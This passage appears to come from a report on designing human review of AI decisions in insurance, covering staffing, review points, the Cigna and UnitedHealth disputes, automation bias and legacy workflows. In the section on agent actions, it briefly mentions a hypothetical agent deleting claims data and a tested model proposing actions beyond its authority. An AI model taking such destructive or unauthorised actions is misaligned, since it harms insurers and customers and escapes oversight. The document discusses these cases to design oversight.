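A routing rule is only as good as the staff available to carry it out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an insurer makes 10,000 decisions a month. The rule sends 800 proposed denials to experts at 20 minutes each, and 700 other cases at 15 minutes each:

(800 × 20 + 700 × 15) / 60 ≈ 442 hours

If each reviewer has 110 hours a month for reviews after meetings, training and leave, the planned team of four has 440 hours, slightly less than the work requires.

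Two hours may seem too little to worry about, but queues don't work that way. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply standard queueing theory to people who check AI output. If work arrives at least as fast as people can do it, waiting times grow without limit. Even below that point, the average wait is proportional, other things being equal, to:

ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. This is 4 when the team is 80% busy and 19 when it is 95% busy. A fifth reviewer would bring the insurer down to about 80%.

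The 442 hours also leave out the random sample. Checking 2% of the other 8,500 decisions adds 170 cases, or about 43 hours at 15 minutes each. Five reviewers would then be busy 88% of the time, not counting any appeals that come back to them.

When there are too few reviewers, managers may be tempted to shorten each review. Cutting the review time for each denial from 20 minutes to 15 would nominally free 67 hours. But if experts then corrected only 30% of errors instead of 60%, the break-even p would nearly double, and some of the missed errors would return as complaints and appeals. Bartolucci and Vivo's model suggests that reviews can become shorter even without instructions from managers, because as the queue grows, it becomes rational for reviewers to check fewer outputs and spend less time on each.

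A better response is to cut the number of cases, starting with those queued only because review seemed worth its cost. Yu and colleagues show that when the number of reviews is limited, reviewing the cases with the largest expected saving costs the least. Here, the expected saving is pdL − (1 − p)fM − c. If some reviews take much longer than others, the insurer should rank cases by expected saving per minute of review.

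Ranking cases by the expected gain from review can produce a very different queue from sending experts the cases the AI is least sure about. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows that reviewing the cases with a predicted probability closest to 50% is best when all errors count equally, but in insurance some errors matter more than others. If an expert corrects 60% of errors, the expected gain from review, before costs, is $54 for a $200 claim with a 45% chance of error and $1,200 for a $40,000 claim with a 5% chance.

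Some evidence suggests that planning for costs and workloads together helps. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) tested a method that assigns fraud cases to teams of nine analysts, each with a limited capacity. The method reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4%. The analysts were simulated, so the gain in a real fraud team could be smaller.

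If the insurer in the example could not hire more reviewers, it might aim to keep its four reviewers 90% busy, which gives 396 hours. After the 800 denials and the sample, they would have time for about 350 of the 700 other cases. The insurer would send them every one of those 700 that involves severe harm and rank the rest.

The insurer can also have its software propose fewer denials. Many small claims cost less to pay than to dispute, and paying them would free adjusters for larger ones, provided the insurer watches for fraud. If experts can't keep up even with the cases they must see because of the law or the risk of severe harm, the insurer has to hire more people or take on less business. It shouldn't let a request be denied by default because nobody reviewed it in time.

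### Review points for drafts and agent actions

The review point for a predictive model is usually obvious, because the score leads to one decision. Generative and agentic systems produce many outputs along the way, and an expert cannot check them all. The insurer therefore has to decide when in the process an expert should review a case, as well as which cases to review.

The loss from an error tends to jump at certain steps. A wrong sentence in a draft letter does no harm until the insurer sends it, and a wrong payment costs nothing until the money leaves the bank. The best review point is usually just before one of these steps, while the insurer can still correct the error easily.

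| Output or action | Why an error is hard to undo | Review point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look up a policy | Nothing has changed | None, but keep a log |
| Summarise medical records | A reviewer may decide from a wrong summary | Before the decision, against the original pages |
| Draft a denial letter | The customer may give up a valid claim | Before sending |
| Change a policy record | Billing and claims systems act on the new record | Before saving |
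| Pay a claim | The money may be hard to recover | Before payment, above a set limit |
| Delete claims data | The data may be gone for good | Don't give the agent this power |

The last row comes from a concern that Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, raised at the NAIC's August meeting. He described an agent that, trying to be helpful, permanently deletes an insurer's claims data to free up storage. He contrasted this with a chatbot misleading a customer, a mistake that a person at the insurer can correct.

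An expert should settle the decision before the software drafts the letter, because a well-written letter can make a weak decision look sound. A second reviewer should then check the draft before it goes out. In Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), the chief executive of Voltaire, which sells software for claims letters, describes a similar process. The adjuster supplies the insurer's position and reasons, the software finds the policy wording and drafts the letter, and the insurer reviews the draft. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the division of work is sensible because the second reviewer can concentrate on whether the letter quotes the policy correctly and gives the adjuster's actual reasons.

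Limiting what an AI agent can do is safer than relying on the instructions it is given. Roy and Singh gave their underwriting system read-only tools and an output form with no field for issuing a policy. In 25 tests of these limits, the model without its critic still suggested actions beyond its authority seven times, but it could not carry them out.

An insurer should also consider whether actions that are routine separately are risky together. Correcting a customer's bank details is routine, and so is paying a $600 claim, but an AI agent that does both within an hour may be sending money to a thief. A person should review the payment before it is sent, even though neither action would need review on its own.

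When every step needs approval, a reviewer who sees forty requests for one claim will soon stop reading them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists practical limits on when a person can intervene, including how often intervention is necessary, how much effort it takes and how urgent the matter is. One approval of a complete proposed payment, with the evidence attached, will often work better than many small ones.

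At the same NAIC meeting, Imsirovic of AM Best named five things that determine how much control an AI system needs. He presented them for discussion, and they are not an NAIC rule. But they are useful for routing because they affect the terms in the formula:

- The importance of the decision affects L and M.
- The system's autonomy affects how many steps it completes before anyone can stop it, and so how far L can grow.
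- The insurer's ability to explain a result affects d, because an expert who can't see the reasons will miss more errors. Mondaq (2026) describes this as being able to reconstruct and explain what the system did.
- The speed at which the system can change affects how long an estimate of p remains valid.
- Dependence on a third party affects whether the insurer can measure p at all, and whether it can override the system.

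Suppose an insurer buys an agent that pays for broken windscreens. The amounts are small and an adjuster can check an invoice against a photograph, so L is low and d is high. But the agent acts alone, and the vendor can change it overnight. The insurer might start by having an adjuster approve every payment, then let the agent pay claims under $500 without approval once adjusters have reviewed several hundred cases and found few errors. It would still review a random sample, limit total daily payments and keep a way to stop the agent. Using the same agent for injury claims would change almost every term, so the insurer would have to start again with an adjuster approving every payment.

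A system can also change while the model stays the same. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models attempted simulated cyberattacks. Their performance improved by 59% without retraining when the institute gave them ten times as much computing budget. An insurer that gives its windscreen agent more time, new tools or wider permissions should therefore treat the old estimate of p as out of date. Until it has checked enough new cases, it should go back to having an adjuster approve every payment.

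## Giving reviewers the time, authority and information to disagree

Even when a routing rule sends the right cases to an expert, errors may go uncorrected because the expert has no time to read the file or no freedom to depart from the software's answer. Patients and journalists have accused two large US health insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, of running reviews with these faults. Both companies dispute the accusations, and neither lawsuit over them has reached trial.

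### Batch denials at Cigna

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna process called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which it will pay for each. When a bill arrives after treatment, software checks the procedure and diagnosis against this list. If they don't match, the claim goes to a Cigna medical director, who is a physician, to sign the denial. PxDx is more than a decade old and works more like a lookup table than a modern AI model, but a physician who reviews a model's recommended denials has much the same task.

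According to former employees, medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

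Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the patients had already been treated, so these decisions denied payment, not care. It declined to give more detail.

Reporters took the numbers from documents they had seen and the account of unopened files from former employees, several of them anonymous. Alan Muney, a former employee whose team created the list, spoke on the record. He said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims, and defended the process as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

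The savings depended on reviewers not reading the files. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and then a medical director, can cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It did so after estimating that the change would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, which is less than a normal review would have cost.

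The insurer's doctors spent 100 hours on the 300,000 claims. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, which is two months' work for about 114 full-time doctors if each has 110 hours a month for reviews. Where the law requires a doctor to review a claim before it is denied, an insurer that can't afford to have a doctor read the claim should pay it.

Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued in California. They argue that PxDx breaches a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim, The Hospitalist reported. On October 30, 2026, plaintiffs asked a federal court there to approve a class of 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

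### UnitedHealth and the predicted discharge date

The case against UnitedHealth concerns patients who need nursing or therapy after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs say the program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, and predicts how long the patient will need care and when she should be discharged.

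UnitedHealth has denied most of the allegations, most recently in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September. It told Healthcare Dive in 2023 that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage determinations.

| Issue | What the plaintiffs allege | What UnitedHealth says | What the court has done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role of nH Predict | It decides when payment stops | It helps people plan care, and physicians decide denials | Left the question for later |
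| Targets | Staff had to keep nursing facility stays within 1% of the predicted days | Denies it | Ordered the company to produce records on staff performance and pay |
| Discipline | The company disciplined and dismissed staff who departed from the prediction | Denies it | Ordered the company to produce disciplinary records |
| Accuracy | The model has a 90% error rate | Denies it | Has not ruled |

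The plaintiffs attribute the 1% target to an investigation by the news outlet STAT. They seem to infer the 90% error rate from successful appeals, which are weak evidence about denials that nobody appealed. UnitedHealth admits much less than the plaintiffs allege. It admits that it bought naviHealth in 2020 for $2.5 billion, that coverage decisions can be made during a patient's stay, and that it refused or ended coverage for particular plaintiffs on certain dates. None of this shows how the prediction affected those decisions.

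The rulings so far are about which claims can proceed and what evidence UnitedHealth must hand over. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that federal Medicare law displaced several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims. Two claims based on the insurance contract survived, and they depend on whether UnitedHealth followed its written statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. An insurer's own policy documents can therefore require it to have people make decisions, even where a state statute does not apply.

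In the same order, the court told UnitedHealth to produce records going back to November 2017 on the performance, pay and discipline of the staff who make recommendations about this care. The court considered the staff's incentives relevant to whether people or software made the decisions. It did not consider the program's source code relevant to that question, and it refused to make the company hand over the code or the program's data.

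The order also cites a Senate report from October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company started using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth took over the reviews when nH Predict came into use, so it is unclear which of the two caused the increase. The court accepted UnitedHealth's evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, so the dispute is about skilled nursing facilities.

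No class has been certified. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to request certification and set a trial-ready date of about December 6, 2027.

UnitedHealth's main defence is its division of labour between care coordinators and physicians. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals. They work directly with patients and facilities, and may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, one of about 122 physicians reviews the case and decides.

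This defence and the allegation about targets could both be true. A coordinator under pressure to end stays on the predicted date could stop approving extra days and refer those patients to a physician, who would then have far more possible denials to review. A physician's signature on every denial would not show whether the coordinators had been free to approve extra days.

The pressure a 1% target would create depends on how a manager applies it. If it applied to each patient, a stay predicted to last 20 days could differ from the prediction by less than five hours. If it applied to the average of many patients, a coordinator could give one patient an extra week, but would have to offset it by sending others home earlier than predicted.

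The alleged failures at the two companies need different remedies. According to the reporters, Cigna's doctors never opened a file and had neither the time nor the information to notice an error, so protecting them from discipline would have done little. UnitedHealth's coordinators did need that protection, on the plaintiffs' account, because they knew their patients but risked their jobs if they acted on what they knew. Longer reviews would have done little to help them. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction when they argue that people can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have the control to change it.

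### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with enough time and no fear of her manager may rely too much on software, a tendency called automation bias. She may follow a wrong recommendation even though the file contradicts it, or miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. For example, an adjuster might deny a water damage claim because the software wrongly cited an exclusion, or pay a forged invoice because no fraud warning appeared.

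Most of the good experiments with professionals come from medicine. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with advice that the radiologists believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had written. The advice was correct for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

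| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted bad advice better than the others, but they still got more than half of those images wrong.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked for the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. The biased model's explanations often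 highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, which should have been a warning. Clinicians who saw them were only 2.3 points more accurate than those who saw the biased advice alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

Training in the use of AI may not be enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. All of them diagnosed six written cases and were free to consult or ignore advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. The trial was small, but that group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others.

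None of these studies tested insurance reviewers, who differ from the participants in ways that could make the bias weaker or stronger. An insurance physician can call the treating doctor, but she may also have a quota and an employer that saves money when she agrees with a denial.

The experiments also included far more bad advice than a good system would give. If the software is right 96% of the time and each review takes 20 minutes, a reviewer will see one error in about eight hours of work. She can reasonably expect the next recommendation to be right, and asking her to be more careful will probably not change that expectation for long.

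### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require or encourage such oversight. He argued that they mistakenly rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors, which research suggests people mostly can't do reliably.

Green thinks that such policies can fail to help and can also do harm. An agency can adopt an algorithm that would be too inaccurate or too controversial to use alone, and reassure the public that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the front-line worker rather than on the officials who chose the system or the company that sold it. Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the plan and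 have to approve it before the agency could adopt it.

He was writing about governments, but his argument fits PxDx well, as former employees describe it. A medical director's signature on the letter refusing to pay for a patient's blood test made a mismatch between two codes look like a doctor's judgment about the patient. A former official told ProPublica that some Cigna executives had feared the process might fall into a "legal gray zone", but the legal department approved it. The lawyers might have found it harder to approve a system that sent denials without a doctor's name.

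One reply to Green is that oversight often fails because organisations design it badly, and that they can design it better. Gaube and colleagues agree that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Besides the person who reviews single cases, they want others to watch for patterns across many decisions, with the power to retrain or redesign the system, and compliance staff to enforce the rules.

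Another reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other roles, such as giving reasons, taking responsibility and treating the affected person with dignity. But a physician who has not read the file cannot fill these roles either, so this reply helps only insurers that already review cases properly.

Health insurers have another answer to Green where software may approve care but only a physician may deny it. If the physician reviews only proposed denials, the worst she can do to a patient is uphold the software's decision. If she overturns a denial by mistake, the insurer loses money, sometimes on care that the patient did not need. Green could respond that the insurer might not have risked automating so many denials without a physician's signature.

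Green is right that requiring human review doesn't prove the review is good. His remedy suits insurers better than abandoning review, which they can't legally do in many states. Before relying on reviewers to make up for a model's errors, an insurer should plant known errors in test files and count how many the reviewers find.

### Choosing the reviewer and what she sees first

The mammography results give only indirect support for matching the reviewer's specialty to the case, because they come from comparing levels of experience within a single specialty. Someone who knows a field well can form her own judgment and compare it with the software's output.

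Specialists cost more and are harder to find. Splitting a team by specialty also makes queues longer, because the only neurologist may have a week's backlog while the cardiologist has nothing to do. Where the law allows, an insurer could reserve specialists for proposed denials that depend on clinical judgment and let a nurse confirm that a form is missing.

A reviewer can also write down her own decision before she sees the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and similar ways of making people think before they accept advice. Among their 199 online participants, those who used these designs followed wrong advice less often than those who simply saw the AI's answer with an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so an insurer shouldn't choose a design by asking reviewers which one they like.

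Evidence from professionals gives less support for having reviewers decide before they see the AI's opinion. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those who used conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant. The AI alone scored 90%, so clinicians risked less by following it. Deciding first should matter more where the AI makes errors that an expert can catch.

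Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation also takes a lot of time when the file is long. In Roy and Singh's study, underwriters took less than a tenth as long to review a case the AI had prepared as to do one by hand. An insurer that made underwriters reach their own decision first on every commercial account would lose nearly all of that saving. Deciding first is more practical for proposed denials of medical care, which often depend on a few pages. For long files, software could help the reviewer find the relevant pages while hiding its recommendation. It should also hide its summary, because a summary can make one answer seem obvious without recommending it.

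When the AI's output does appear, each statement in it should link to its source page, which should open beside the output so that the reviewer can check whether the statement is true. The explanations that failed in the respiratory experiment did not allow this check, because they showed clinicians only what had influenced the model.

Links from a summary to its source pages can narrow the reviewer's search and make words taken out of context look like confirmation. The reviewer needs to see the whole page, including its heading and date, and be able to search the rest of the file for facts the summary left out.

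### Reading time and written reasons

A minimum reading time would have stopped a doctor from signing 50 denials in 10 seconds, but it can't make anyone read. If the sign-off button is disabled for three minutes, a busy reviewer can answer email while waiting. A fixed minimum also wastes time on simple cases, such as a request for a treatment the policy explicitly excludes.

Review time is better used as a warning sign. The software can record which pages a reviewer opened and for how long, and a supervisor can look into denials that took less time than anyone would need to read the essential pages. The insurer should set this limit by timing careful reviewers on similar files. It should tell reviewers that it keeps these records, and managers should not use them to rank reviewers by speed, because that would make review time another performance score.

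*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that participants in a simulated flying task who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias. The study is old and did not involve insurance professionals, but it gives a reason to score reviewers on accuracy rather than on how many cases they clear.

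Many companies ask reviewers for written reasons only when they override the software, which makes agreement the easier choice. If an override needs a five-minute note and agreement needs one click, a reviewer with doubts about 12 cases can save an hour by agreeing with the software on all of them. The insurer should therefore require reasons of about the same length for agreeing and overriding.

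A short form is enough if the reviewer has to give facts. She could name the policy term or clinical criterion that decided the case, the page that supports her decision, and the best evidence against that decision. "I agree with the recommendation" would not count as a reason.

Writing reasons for 800 proposed denials a month would take 40 hours at three minutes each. Reviewers will be tempted to have an AI draft them, but the insurer should not allow this, because the reasons would then show only that the software could generate a justification for its own answer. Reviewers will also develop stock phrases, which a supervisor can look for by comparing reasons across files. The same sentence on forty patients' denials suggests that reviewers did not consider each patient individually.

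### Power to override, and a second expert

A reviewer has real authority if her decision takes effect when she signs it. If overrides need a manager's approval and agreements don't, the insurer is discouraging disagreement, regardless of its written policy. Tying a reviewer's bonus to her agreement rate or to the average length of patients' stays also discourages disagreement, and productivity targets left over from an older process can too.

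The best evidence that this matters would be the records that UnitedHealth must now produce, but they are not yet public, and the allegation about discipline remains unproven. Without waiting for the outcome, an insurer can state in writing that it will not punish anyone for an override made in good faith, keep override rates out of pay and performance reviews, and let reviewers report pressure to someone outside the claims department. Examiners may also ask about these arrangements.

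Reviewers whose authority to disagree is protected will make some bad overrides. When the software is accurate, wrongly overriding even a small share of its correct decisions can outweigh the errors that reviewers correct. An insurer can have another expert check a sample of both overrides and agreements, and offer training to reviewers who are often wrong. Checking only the overrides would put reviewers under pressure to agree again.

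Some cases should go to a second expert before the decision takes effect, but a second opinion is of little use if it starts from the first expert's conclusion. Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose insurance plan Cigna managed, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, ProPublica reported.

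The second expert should therefore read the file without seeing the AI's output or the first decision. The insurer also needs a rule for disagreements, since it can't take the average of an approval and a denial. One option is to deny care only if both physicians would deny it. If each would wrongly deny 10% of the patients who qualify, and their errors were independent, the chance of a wrong denial would fall to 1%. But if each would also wrongly approve 10% of the patients who don't qualify, the chance of a wrong approval would rise to 19%. The same confusing note may also mislead both physicians, so wrong denials would fall by less.

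Second opinions also lengthen the queue. In the earlier staffing example, the insurer's five reviewers were busy 88% of the time. Giving 10% of its 800 proposed denials a second 20-minute review would add about 27 hours of review time a month. The team would then be busy 93% of the time, and the average wait would nearly double under the standard formula for several reviewers who share one queue. Second opinions are therefore best kept for denials where the first physician is unsure or an error would cause severe harm.

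### One proposed denial in twenty minutes

Suppose the software recommends denying inpatient rehabilitation to the stroke patient, on the grounds that she could recover with therapy at home. According to its summary, she walks without help. In a weak process, a physician sees the recommendation and the summary on one screen, finds them consistent and signs within a minute.

The redesigned review uses the 20 minutes that the earlier staffing example allowed for each proposed denial.

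| Minutes | What the reviewer does | What the screen shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–1 | Confirms that she is a rehabilitation physician and treats stroke patients | The request and its deadline, with no recommendation |
| 1–9 | Reads the referral, the neurologist's note and the therapists' assessments | Original pages and a search box |
| 9–11 | Records a provisional approval, because the patient needs two people to help her stand but can manage about three hours of therapy a day | A short form, which locks when she saves it |
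| 11–14 | Reads the AI's recommendation and follows the link from "walks without help" | The therapist's full page, where the words appear under a heading about life before the stroke |
| 14–16 | Checks whether therapy at home would be safe, and finds that the patient lives alone up a flight of stairs | The social worker's note, which the summary left out |
| 16–19 | Writes her reasons, cites three pages and reports the error in the summary | The form for reasons, which is the same for approvals and denials |
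| 19–20 | Signs the approval | Confirmation that it has taken effect, with no manager's approval needed |

The provisional decision matters most at minute 11. By then the physician has read that the patient can't stand without two people, so the summary's statement that the patient walks without help looks wrong, and the physician has a reason to open the therapist's page. If the physician had read the summary first, she might have attributed the patient's difficulty with standing to a bad day.

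Some files take longer than 20 minutes to review. If the hospital had sent no therapy notes from after the stroke, the physician would need to call the treating doctor and should be able to put the case on hold without the delay counting against her. The insurer must still meet its legal deadline, so someone has to request the missing notes that day.

If the physician had provisionally decided to deny the request, she would still check the AI's summary against the file, because she and the AI could agree by making the same mistake. She would then write down her reasons for the denial and the strongest evidence for approving the stay. If there were any serious doubt, the file would go to another rehabilitation physician, because weeks without rehabilitation could do lasting harm. The second physician would start with the original pages and an empty form.

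## Stopping the old workflow from returning

Even a well-designed review can fade within a few years as staff return to their old way of working. An insurer's legacy workflow is the procedures, systems, targets and habits it had before it introduced the AI, and most of it stays in place unless someone removes it.

### How an old process survives

An insurer might buy software that reads applications for small commercial property policies and proposes terms. If the insurer changes nothing else, applications still arrive in the same mailbox and wait for the same underwriter, who now has one more document to read. If an application waits three days for someone to open it, the software does little to speed up the decision, even if it finishes in two minutes.

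Old referral limits can also undermine a new routing rule. For example, the new rule might send 15% of applications to senior underwriters, while a rule from 2009 still refers every building insured for more than $500,000. If construction costs have risen since then, the senior underwriters might receive 60% of applications and have too little time for the ones that need their review.

Staff may also keep their spreadsheets. An assistant might retype the data the software has extracted because she doesn't trust it, or because the pricing tool accepts only a spreadsheet. Retyping adds errors, and when she corrects a figure in only one place, the insurer has two conflicting records.

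Speed targets often outlast the process they came from. If managers still count files closed per day, as Cigna did in its PxDx scorecards, an underwriter who reads the original documents will look slow.

The problem is hardest to notice when an older rules engine (software that applies fixed if-then rules) can override the reviewer's decision. For example, an underwriter might accept a shop because the owner replaced the roof in 2021 and attached the invoice. Overnight, the engine reads the original roof date from a property record, applies a rule against roofs more than 20 years old and changes the acceptance to a refusal. The broker receives a refusal that no person decided on, and the underwriter may never find out.

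If staff ignore the AI, the insurer pays for software but makes the same kind of decisions as before, with the same wide disagreement between underwriters that Kahneman found. The new review can also have no effect, in which case the AI's errors reach customers with a person's name on them, or an older system discards the expert's corrections.

Both can happen in one office. An underwriter might price large accounts her own way and sign the small ones without reading them. An underwriter who ignores the AI may need a better tool or evidence that it works, while one who signs everything needs time and the authority to disagree. Telling staff to trust the AI more could lead those who now ignore it to accept its output without checking.

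### What the evidence shows

At the NAIC's summer meeting in August 2026, Wisconsin's insurance commissioner, Nathan Houdek, asked Imsirovic of AM Best where companies struggle most in governing AI. According to the minutes, Imsirovic answered that too many companies use various tools without redesigning their operating model (how they organise work and responsibility).

He called the result "fragile tool layering", in which a company adds a tool to an existing process without changing the workflow or who is accountable for it. He said companies get into this position without deciding to. A pilot works, more people use the tool for more purposes, and the company realises only later that the process around it wasn't adapted. He thought a well-designed predictive model in a weak operating environment could create more risk than a more advanced system that a company had integrated properly.

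Imsirovic talks to many insurers, but he told the regulators that AM Best has no official process for gathering data on AI governance. His account of the problem is therefore an informed impression, not a measure of how common it is. Roy and Singh likewise describe AI adoption in underwriting as fragmented, with insurers automating parts of the process rather than whole workflows. The output of each automated part then has to go back into the old process.

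Consulting firms make stronger claims. In 2026, BCG estimated that about 70% of AI's potential value comes from managing change, getting staff to adopt the tools, and redesigning jobs and operating models. BCG sells advice on all of these.

Field studies inside insurers are rare and small. *Creative Uses of AI Systems and their Explanations* (2022) is based on interviews with, and observation of, five claims staff who used claim-classification software at a Swiss insurer. That is too few people to show how often staff work around such a tool.

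Better evidence comes from criminal courts. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has a task somewhat like an underwriter's, because both predict a risk from a file and may have a statistical score to help. In 2011, Kentucky passed a law requiring risk assessment in bail decisions. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), law professor Megan Stevenson studied the law's effects using data on more than a million criminal cases.

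The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the assessments became mandatory. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, and Stevenson said that "judges were going back to their prior ways."

The effect on who left jail was smaller still. American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. The median judge departed from the recommended default about two-thirds of the time. Judges may behave similarly in sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that risk scores influenced sentences but that judges appeared to use them less over time.

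These results complicate the research on automation bias, in which professionals followed bad advice too readily. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to a risk tool, argues that many researchers assume without evidence that officials rely on such tools uncritically. An insurer shouldn't assume either that its staff will follow the AI too readily or that they will resist it. It also needs to measure results for longer than three months, because a project team in Kentucky that stopped then would have recorded a success.

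### When staff are right to keep an old step

The Kentucky judges may have had better reasons than habit. Stevenson found that as releases increased, so did missed court appearances and crime by defendants awaiting trial. A state might reasonably accept these increases to keep fewer people in jail, but a judge could also reasonably worry about them.

Insurers also keep some old steps because of a law or a past loss. Suppose an insurer inspects the ducts above commercial ovens because a duct fire once destroyed a restaurant it covered. If the inspections work, its records will show few duct fires since then, so the inspections will look unnecessary to anyone who studies only the records. A model trained on those records would also miss the reason for the inspections. An underwriter who remembers the fire may be the only person who can explain the step.

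Staff may also have good reasons to doubt a new tool. PwC's *AI and the insurance workforce* (2026) describes a large life insurer whose underwriters pointed to earlier technology projects that had stalled or barely changed their work. The insurer responded by completing two AI projects with clear sponsorship and dedicated resources, and PwC says staff became more optimistic. This is a consultant's account of a success, but it seems sensible to show underwriters a tool that works before asking them to give up one they know.

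When an assistant keeps using her old spreadsheet, her manager should ask why before forbidding it. If she says that the software misreads building values, the manager can compare the software's values with those in 50 original applications. If the assistant is right, the insurer needs to fix the software before it removes the spreadsheet.

### Replacing the process for a small property application

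For example, a bakery in a brick building from 1962 might apply for $900,000 of property cover. The insurer wants software to prepare the file and an underwriter to review it when the routing rule requires it.

The software might resemble the system in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026), which handles small commercial applications. It retrieves the relevant underwriting rules, checks whether the application is complete, fetches outside data and re-evaluates its answer where several rules interact. The researchers intended it to sort and document cases, with underwriters still exercising judgment. They tested it with a simulated guidebook and simulated outside data, so an insurer would have to test such a system on its own applications.

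Before switching, the insurer should list every step in the old process. The project team should watch staff handle real applications, because written procedures tend to leave out the spreadsheets and telephone calls. The team then records why each step exists, decides whether to keep, change or remove it, and gives it an owner with the power to carry out that decision. An invented list for the bakery's application might look like this:

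| Old step | Why it exists | Decision | Owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant retypes the application into a spreadsheet | The old policy system could not add up values across buildings | Remove | Operations manager |
| Senior underwriter sees every building insured for over $500,000 | Few small businesses reached this limit in 2009 | Change: raise the limit to $1.5 million | Chief underwriter |
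| Inspector checks the ducts above commercial ovens | A duct fire destroyed a restaurant in 2016 | Keep | Head of inspections |
| Rules engine refuses any roof over 20 years old | Old roofs led to large hail losses | Change: the engine flags the roof and an underwriter decides | Underwriting systems manager |
| Assistant checks the owner's name against sanctions lists | The law prohibits insuring people on them | Keep | Compliance officer |
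| Each underwriter must close 12 files a day | Brokers complained about slow quotes | Change: measure the time from application to quote | Head of underwriting |

The table shows job titles, but the real list should also include names. If nobody knows why a step exists, its owner should ask the legal department and search past claims and audit findings before removing it.

Under the new process, the software detects that the bakery's form omits its ovens and sends the broker a question about them. The building's value no longer triggers a referral to a senior underwriter. An inspector still checks the ducts. The engine flags the roof because the property record dates it to 1998. An underwriter then reads the invoice for a new roof in 2021 and accepts the application, and the engine can't reverse her decision.

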